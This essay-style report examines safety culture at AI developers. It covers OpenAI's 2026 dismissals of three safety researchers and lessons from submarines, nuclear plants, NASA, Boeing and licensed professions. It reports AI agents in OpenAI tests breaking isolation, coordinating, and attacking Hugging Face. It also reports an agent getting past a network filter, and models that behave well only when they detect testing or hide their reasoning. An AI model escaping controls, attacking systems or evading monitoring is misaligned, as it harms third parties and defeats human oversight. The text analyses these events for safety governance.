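Some people keep objecting after they leave, although Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both left OpenAI, signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024. According to Fortune, both also signed an open letter against the company's restructuring the following year. A former employee who keeps their shares and has nothing to fear from a manager can be a more persistent critic than a current one, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

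### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Wang helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for signs that they were pursuing aims of their own. Korbak worked on "monitorability", or how well people can detect a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

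Balesni and Korbak had been outspoken in public. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, Korbak wrote the next day that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, staff at several companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says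 he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had the company's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at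 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

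The researchers had answered the accusations in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied being the source of the leak and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was being dismissed for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

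They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and wrote that nobody had ever raised it with them. All three say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved, who received it or what the further breach of trust was. In their letter, the House Democrats asked about the information, who received it and why sharing it was a reason for dismissal. It's also unclear who spoke to The Information, though Greenblatt denies that he did.

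Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. Former employees also pointed to the company's record. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says it had earlier formally warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said the company questioned him at length before dismissing him about his views on safety and the Superalignment team's loyalty. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

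There are several reasons to doubt that OpenAI was trying to silence critics. Hundreds of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and there is no public sign that it dismissed the rest of them. A company whose most valuable secret appears in the press will look for the source, whatever its employees think about safety. Congress and regulators were also already watching, so trying to silence critics that month would have been a serious misjudgement.

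A third possibility is that the leak inquiry was sincere but reached the wrong conclusion. Any such inquiry starts with the people who talk most to outsiders, and doing so was part of these researchers' jobs at OpenAI. Balesni seems to find this plausible. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". On the day of OpenAI's statement, however, he had written that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

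The public evidence doesn't settle which of these is right. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public, but they don't explain why, if the three's account is correct, it wouldn't tell them in writing what they had done. An outside lawyer could read the investigators' findings in confidence and say publicly whether they justified dismissal.

Colleagues who can't tell what the offence was may become more cautious than OpenAI intended. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. OpenAI disputes that it has given them reason to be afraid. Few of them have commented publicly, which could be because they are frightened or because they know something they aren't free to repeat.

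In their letter, the researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to protect open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three requests. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

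One of the assessors soon made a similar complaint. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said in December that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had promised. Mark Chen replied for OpenAI that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

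### Loyalty to an employer and to a field

The dismissals reflect an underlying conflict that would exist even if everyone involved had behaved perfectly. The three researchers belonged to a community that extends across companies. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found Apollo, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025, before Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI, all three worked on a paper arguing that companies should preserve readable chains of thought. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For people with these careers, discussing their work with someone at another organisation is a normal part of research.

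Their employer has good reasons to see it differently, since a model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The researchers saw Greenblatt as a friendly colleague, but OpenAI's security staff saw him as an outsider who campaigned publicly on the company's choices while also helping to investigate it. Automatically deleting messages is a sensible precaution against phone theft, but it also means that neither the employer nor the employee can prove what the employee told an outsider.

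The conflict is especially sharp over monitorability. Researchers were trying to negotiate a shared rule against designs that hide a model's reasoning. Companies can't credibly agree to such a rule unless each can find out whether the others are following it, but a model's design is the information they guard most closely. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like an employee's in October, it excluded model architectures because it thought the risk of leaks was too high.

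Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, could face a small version of this problem. Suppose she finds that a new model behaves well only when it detects that she is testing it. A friend at another company may have seen the same thing and know how to get round it, and a five-minute call could save Ruth a month of repeating that team's work. But by asking, she would reveal that her employer has such a model, and if the company found out, it could call the conversation a leak.

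Written rules would help her, which is why the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups. The terms of Apollo's assessment partly do this. Apollo's team can discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, so those employees know that the conversation is allowed. But formal conversations go on record, so someone who wanted to tell an assessor about a problem that managers were ignoring would have to do so formally or find an unapproved way. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on".

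### Why resignations are a poor measure of discontent

A run of public resignations is not a reliable sign of how unhappy a company's staff are, though people often treat it as one. The two invented cases below show why. In each, five of a company's 5,000 employees resign in a year and criticise it publicly.

| | Few are dissatisfied | Many are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied staff | 100 (2% of 5,000) | 2,000 (40% of 5,000) |
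| Of these, resign within the year | 20 (20%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Of these, criticise the company publicly | 5 (25%) | 5 (10%) |

When five people from a company criticise it publicly, an outsider can't tell whether few or many of their colleagues are also dissatisfied. If many are, most may stay because their shares are about to vest, or because they think they can do more good inside. Those who leave may mostly keep quiet, perhaps because they want to work in the industry again.

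The number of public critics can also change without any change in opinion. If the company lists its shares and 200 dissatisfied employees can then afford to retire, more of them will resign and speak out. A dismissal that frightens people could lead fewer to do so.

An anonymous survey would measure discontent more directly. An outside organisation could ask all 5,000 employees the same questions every six months, such as whether they trust the company to delay a dangerous model and whether they have recently kept a safety concern to themselves. It should publish how many people answered, because those who don't reply may differ from those who do. If 3,000 reply and 600 of them are dissatisfied, that is 20% of the replies, but the share of the whole workforce could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone who didn't reply is content, to 52%, if all of them are dissatisfied.

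Repeating the survey would show how answers change over time. If 10% of OpenAI's staff had said in August that they were keeping concerns to themselves and 25% had said so in November, that would be fairly good evidence that the dismissals had frightened people, though other events that autumn might also have contributed.

Even then, an improving score could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are dissatisfied, 500 of them leave, and the company replaces them with satisfied newcomers. The dissatisfied share falls from 20% to 10%, although the company has only lost critics, as Nigeria's railways did. The company could detect some of this by reporting the results separately by the year people joined, and more of it by asking people why they are leaving.

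Staff also have to believe that the survey is anonymous, which may be difficult at a company that has asked employees to unlock their phones. Survey researchers can address this by having each person privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but researchers can still estimate how many employees would sincerely say yes. If 60% of the answers are "yes", about 50 points come from coins that landed heads. The other 10 points come from the half of the staff who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees would sincerely say yes. If all 5,000 took part and followed the instructions, this estimate would usually be within three percentage points of the truth.

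## Comparison with high-reliability organisations

If a staff survey shows that employees are keeping worries to themselves, the company has to get them to speak up and get managers to act on what they hear. Navies, nuclear plants and airlines have worked on this for decades, usually starting after a disaster. Researchers call the most successful of them high-reliability organisations, because they run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

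### Safety teams and safety culture

A safety culture is the habits a whole organisation shares for noticing, reporting and acting on danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers popularised the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, according to *Unsafe at any AUC*. Even a better safety department at the plant would have had no say over those quotas. The delay put the reactor into a dangerous state that the late shift didn't recognise.

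A strong safety team can therefore exist in a company with a weak safety culture. Jan Leike led one of the best-known alignment teams in the world. When he resigned from OpenAI, he complained about the company's "safety culture", not his team's research (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). A safety team can only examine what other people show it, and its advice only matters if somebody with authority follows it.

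For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked with complex engineered systems. A systems engineer said other engineers might keep details from a safety team they considered not "technical enough". A consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer recruits. The sample is small and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how common these problems are at frontier developers.

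### The five habits of Weick and Sutcliffe

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two American management scholars, described what reliable organisations have in common in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They relied heavily on fieldwork that researchers at Berkeley had done on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. They found five habits:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors as signs that something bigger may be wrong.
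- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first convenient explanation of an odd event.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers know what is happening on the front line now, as well as what the plan says.
- Commitment to resilience: people expect some errors to get through and practise containing them.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

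A story from the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson shows several of these habits. A seaman noticed that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. He reported the loss, and the ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony, which showed the sailors watching that they could safely admit an expensive mistake.

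Weick and Sutcliffe picked organisations that were already doing well, which weakens their evidence. An aircraft carrier that later had a terrible accident might have shown the same habits the year before.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that good habits could never be enough to prevent accidents in some systems. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Each fault was minor and the operators' reasoning made sense, but together the faults and the response caused part of the core to melt.

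In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to step in. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact. Complexity also requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict obedience to central rules, and Perrow doubted an organisation could have both. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

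Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected reliability theory to do better, because nobody had started a nuclear war by accident, but he found a long series of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

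Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The alarm was a safety device, but linking the bases had created a new way to start a war. He also found that the armed forces learned less from their near misses than they could have, partly because people hid embarrassing facts. Defenders of reliability theory can answer that the officer did stop the planes. Researchers have never settled the dispute, because one side can always attribute a decade without accidents to luck and the other to skill.

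If Weick and Sutcliffe are right, an AI developer should train its staff and change its habits. If Perrow is right, it should avoid building systems that are both complex and fast-moving, or accept that some will fail badly.

### Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

The submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The Navy had tested a sample of Thresher's joints before the dive, found about one in seven below standard, and sent the submarine to sea without checking the rest.

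Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to the parts that keep a submarine watertight and let it recover from flooding. Builders have to produce objective evidence that each of these parts meets its specification, such as a test record, and an experienced engineer's assurance doesn't count.

SUBSAFE also divides authority among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an independent technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a separate safety organisation checks compliance. The manager can choose only among options the technical authority has approved, so can't lower the standard when under pressure to deliver a submarine on time.

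The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts Scorpion as covered by SUBSAFE, but the Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had never certified the submarine. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Navy had cut safety work from Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so it is unclear whether the missing work mattered. Better materials and designs also contributed to the improved record.

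SUBSAFE staff learn about Thresher in regular training. This founding story is about an organisation whose carelessness killed its own people. It gives staff who identify with that organisation a reason to suspect their own work, whereas AI developers' founding stories mostly encourage suspicion of rivals.

### Three Mile Island and peer inspection

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, many American electricity companies treated a reactor as another way to boil water. Nine months after the accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, and it recruited many other people from the nuclear navy. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how these navy veterans gave a scattered industry a shared professional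 identity.

Companies joined INPO because a second meltdown at any plant might have led the public to close them all, which is what Rees's title refers to. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, and then rate it. Chief executives learned the ratings together at a private meeting. A poor grade humiliated them in front of the people whose opinion they cared about most, and could also raise their company's insurance premiums.

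Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. It pressed the plant's owner hard, and the company's top executives left.

The outside assessors who began working at OpenAI in November 2026 are the nearest equivalent at an AI developer. Their access is narrower than INPO's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards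 exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo Research is spending four months at OpenAI with a team of six and will publish two reports. This gives it one advantage over INPO's teams, whose reports are confidential. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

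INPO's model would be hard for AI developers to copy in full. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant, whereas AI developers guard their designs too closely to let a rival's engineer watch a training run for two weeks. But AI developers share one of the nuclear industry's motives, because an incident at one company can bring scrutiny to the others. Governments and the press examined all the developers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

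### NASA: Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor that built the boosters recommended waiting because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA's managers challenged them, and the contractor's managers overruled their own engineers.

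Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent years on the records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed they had broken them to keep to a schedule. Each time the shuttle's O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. The next flight then started from this new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad followed it. This can happen without anyone lying, and the people involved can feel careful throughout.

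In 2003 seven more astronauts died when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Many earlier flights had also lost foam, and staff had come to think of this as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The accident board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

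The board also examined why NASA's large safety organisation had made so little difference. Much of its money came from the programmes it was supposed to check. Its staff attended the important meetings during the flight but mostly stayed silent. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule, and used SUBSAFE and the Navy's reactor programme as models. The Navy had studied the Challenger accident more systematically than NASA had, and the board pointed out that the reactor programme had taught its lessons to more than 5,000 of its people.

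Safety teams at AI developers are set up more like NASA's than the Navy's. The company whose launches they check funds them, and since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to an executive who also runs research. She may protect them well, but the Columbia board argued that safety shouldn't depend on who holds such a job.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing had told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing hadn't told pilots about. An AI developer can make a similar mistake by assuming that a safeguard that worked on one model will work on a more capable one.

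Congress then ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel read thousands of pages of company documents, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had adopted the right vocabulary and procedures, but many employees didn't understand them. Some weren't sure which of several reporting channels to use or whether to trust them.

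The panel looked closely at Boeing engineers who check designs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Of all these groups, they are the most similar to an AI safety team, because they are paid by Boeing but work partly for the public. Boeing had reorganised their unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought this was an improvement, but noted that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

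### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. One of the two models, an unreleased research model, was responsible for most of this activity.

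OpenAI had several warnings. Months earlier, two employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't monitoring such tests properly. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The team had also seen an agent using a message board, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). In early July the agents used one internal service so heavily that it failed. Staff opened a security investigation and locked the service down, but didn't yet grasp how much the agents were doing.

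Stopping the agents depended on people, because the systems that review and block risky actions in OpenAI's commercial products weren't running in the tests. The company found that these systems would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Without them, somebody had to notice the behaviour, understand it and interrupt work that the company wanted finished. The agents did much of the damage within 13 hours, so an attack that began in the evening could have been mostly over by the next morning.

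OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It promised stronger monitoring and more centralised incident handling, which suggests that people who saw parts of the problem hadn't combined what they knew. The company deserves some credit for publishing a timeline that makes it look bad. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, and a research team that tests hacking agents probably sees strange behaviour every week.

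The published reviews explain much more about the agents than about the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, concentrated on the topics in its title. Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes the thezvi newsletter, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident.

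The employees' reasoning matters because the same timeline could have very different causes. The team that saw the message board in May might have decided that it was harmless, and then treated the next sign as harmless too, as happened at NASA. Or it might have been alarmed but failed to persuade anyone, or reported the matter to people who never connected it to the outage. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right for OpenAI. The Columbia board could tell such explanations apart because it interviewed the managers and published their emails.

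### The five habits at AI developers

Safety teams are preoccupied with failure in their models, since they spend their days trying to make models misbehave. They seem to have paid less attention to failures in the company's own work. OpenAI treated its tests as a way of finding danger, and only an attack on another company showed how dangerous the tests themselves could be. According to ITPro, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their AI systems had acted outside their set limits.

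The July outage shows why high-reliability organisations resist simple explanations. A service can fail for many ordinary reasons, and fixing it can seem to resolve the problem. If the two employees' account is right, sensitivity to operations was also poor, because executives responded to their warning by citing the launch schedule.

The evidence on resilience is more mixed. 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* reports that an agent got round a network filter in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the run automatically as it should have, and OpenAI then ended it. The alert provided a backup when the automatic stop failed, as layered protection is meant to do, but a company that had just had such a serious incident might have been expected to test that stop.

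Deference to expertise is the hardest habit to judge from outside. Anyone on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can stop a landing without having to persuade anyone first. It is unclear whether a junior tester at any frontier developer could stop an evaluation and be thanked for it, even if she turned out to be wrong.

### Robinson and iterative deployment

When he left OpenAI, David Robinson concluded from the incident that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He thought a frontier developer should resemble a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that an inevitable human error can't lead to disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He argued that AI companies have far less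 of both, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. He didn't expect them to work this out alone. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

OpenAI replied that it was adding outside evaluators and monitoring, tightening security in its research and testing systems, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, but Robinson's complaint was about people who had succeeded by being confident, and better monitoring doesn't change who makes the decisions.

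OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative deployment relied partly on its own history. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company presented its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as an outdated approach from when it expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 release decision, disagreed. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which made it an early case of iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a company can release in steps and still be very cautious, and Robinson's criticism really applies to releasing quickly and fixing problems afterwards.

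The history of other industries supports OpenAI more than Robinson's comparison suggests, because they also learned by trial and error. The Navy created SUBSAFE after Thresher sank, and electricity companies created INPO after Three Mile Island. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes aviation's lessons as written in blood. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot for us and the world". The attack apparently killed nobody, so if it leads the AI industry to reform itself, the industry will have learned with fewer deaths than the airlines did.

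But this way of learning only works if the early failures are survivable. The Navy built safer submarines after losing Thresher, but nobody could use the lessons of an accident that ended human control over AI. The incident also exposed a gap in iterative deployment, which is a policy for releasing models and so did not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has partly accepted this. When it announced its two-week training pause in August, it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

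Perrow would object to Robinson for a different reason, which is that extra layers of protection can make a system harder to understand, as the alarm in Wisconsin did. Large groups of AI agents look complex in Perrow's sense, because they turned a piece of internal software into a message board that nobody had planned. They can also act much faster than people can respond. In one respect, though, AI development is safer than a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down. A company that catches a problem in a test early enough can stop the test and lose only a few days' work, which is a strong argument for making tests easy to stop.

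### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear engineers know what a meltdown is and can list many of the ways one could start, but AI researchers have no such list. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said in September that there was no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that all the companies were improvising (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)). A nuclear safety specialist could teach OpenAI's staff to investigate an outage properly, but not how to check that a model behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Robinson seems to agree, since he asked for outside expertise and also for new science on this problem.

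Reliable organisations also learn from repetition. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and recovers thousands of planes, while Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches in three and a half years. Twelve launches without a catastrophe prove very little, because even if each one carried a 22% chance of catastrophe, all 12 would go well about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 launches without a catastrophe, which would take nearly 900 years at Robinson's pace.

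Developers can partly avoid this problem by counting smaller events. They run agents in enormous numbers, so they could record every attempt to bypass a restriction and investigate each one as an airline investigates a near miss. The record would be useful only if small failures resemble large ones, which is more plausible for agents breaking out of tests than for a future model that hides its intentions.

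The technology also changes too quickly for experience to build up. The Navy can inspect a submarine against a design that stays much the same for decades, but a developer may replace its best model within months, and what testers learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. Rapid staff growth is probably a smaller obstacle, because aircraft carriers replace much of their crew every few years and cope by training people constantly.

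INPO was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and government inspectors have overseen airlines for generations. AI developers have no regulator with comparable experience or powers. In September 2026 six American technology companies promised the White House that they would strengthen their internal controls, but the agreement isn't legally binding. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, proposed a tougher approach in an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, saying that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He also mentioned civil and criminal liability. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but courts normally become involved after the harm, whereas a nuclear inspector can close a plant before an accident, for example because its operators are asleep.

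### Can a company install a safety culture?

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, accepts fewer of these differences. The four researchers who wrote it, one of them at Google, think the AI industry exaggerates how new its problems are. They also reject the movement's focus on catastrophe from hypothetical future systems, so they have less reason than Robinson to worry about failures nobody has seen before. Their argument is strongest for ordinary organisational failures, such as haste or ignored warnings, which look much the same in any industry.

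But they warn that a company can't order a safety culture the way it orders software, because the culture won't take hold if pay, deadlines and promotions all reward something else. Even a good practice can become a ritual. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when colleagues knew the person was only playing a part. A company that appoints an official critic may listen politely and carry on, much as American officials did with those who doubted the Vietnam War.

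*Unsafe at any AUC* offers a more useful precedent from the technology industry. Google and other companies use site reliability engineering to keep huge online services running with very few interruptions. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", or how much failure they will tolerate. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and requires a written review.

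The method works partly because interruptions cost these companies money, so caution also protects profit. It also allows some failure, which makes sense for a slow website but not for a pathogen. Still, agreeing on the consequence beforehand would help Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, who found that a new model seemed to help with a pathogen in one of two runs. At most companies she would have to persuade a manager, a week before launch, that an ambiguous result justified a delay. If the company had decided months earlier to postpone a launch after any positive result until someone outside the team had repeated the test twenty times, she would only have to report what she saw. A manager who wanted to launch anyway would have to explain why in writing.

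## Comparison with professions and in-house watchdogs

A rule that postpones a launch after a worrying test helps only if someone insists on it when a manager wants to launch anyway. That person is defying their employer and may lose their job. Members of some professions have more protection than others when they refuse, and most of that protection comes from outside the company.

### What a licence adds

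A structural engineer who thinks a building is unsafe can refuse to seal the drawings, and the owner usually can't get permission to build without a seal. The owner can dismiss her, but then has to find another licensed engineer to sign, and that engineer could lose his own licence if the building fails. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design.

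AI safety researchers have few of the protections that come with a licence:

| What a licensed profession supplies | What AI safety researchers have |
|---|---|
| Control over who may practise | None; companies hire whom they like |
| A code that members must follow | Voluntary codes and each company's own safety framework |
| A body that can discipline or defend members | Associations with no power over anyone's job |
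| Personal liability for bad work | Very little; fines and lawsuits mostly hit the company |
| A career that survives dismissal | Good prospects, as long as rivals keep hiring |

The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but its harshest penalty for breaking the code is expulsion, and nobody needs to be a member to train a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a newer professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It could write a stricter code, but companies could still hire people who ignored that code.

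Researchers have some advantages that many licensed professionals lack. They can publish, they know most of the others in their field, and several rich companies want to employ them. These advantages do more to protect a researcher who refuses to approve something than to stop the company from getting approval from someone else. If Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, won't approve a test report and leaves for a rival, her old employer can ask a colleague to approve it. If testers were licensed, the colleague would have the same duty as Ruth and as much to lose.

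A professional body can also defend its members, though not always in time. In 1972 San Francisco's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. That October a control fault sent a train off the end of the line at Fremont. The engineers sued, and in 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that an engineer's contract should include an implied right to protect the public. The court never ruled on the argument because the engineers settled for $75,000 between them, about three years after losing their jobs.

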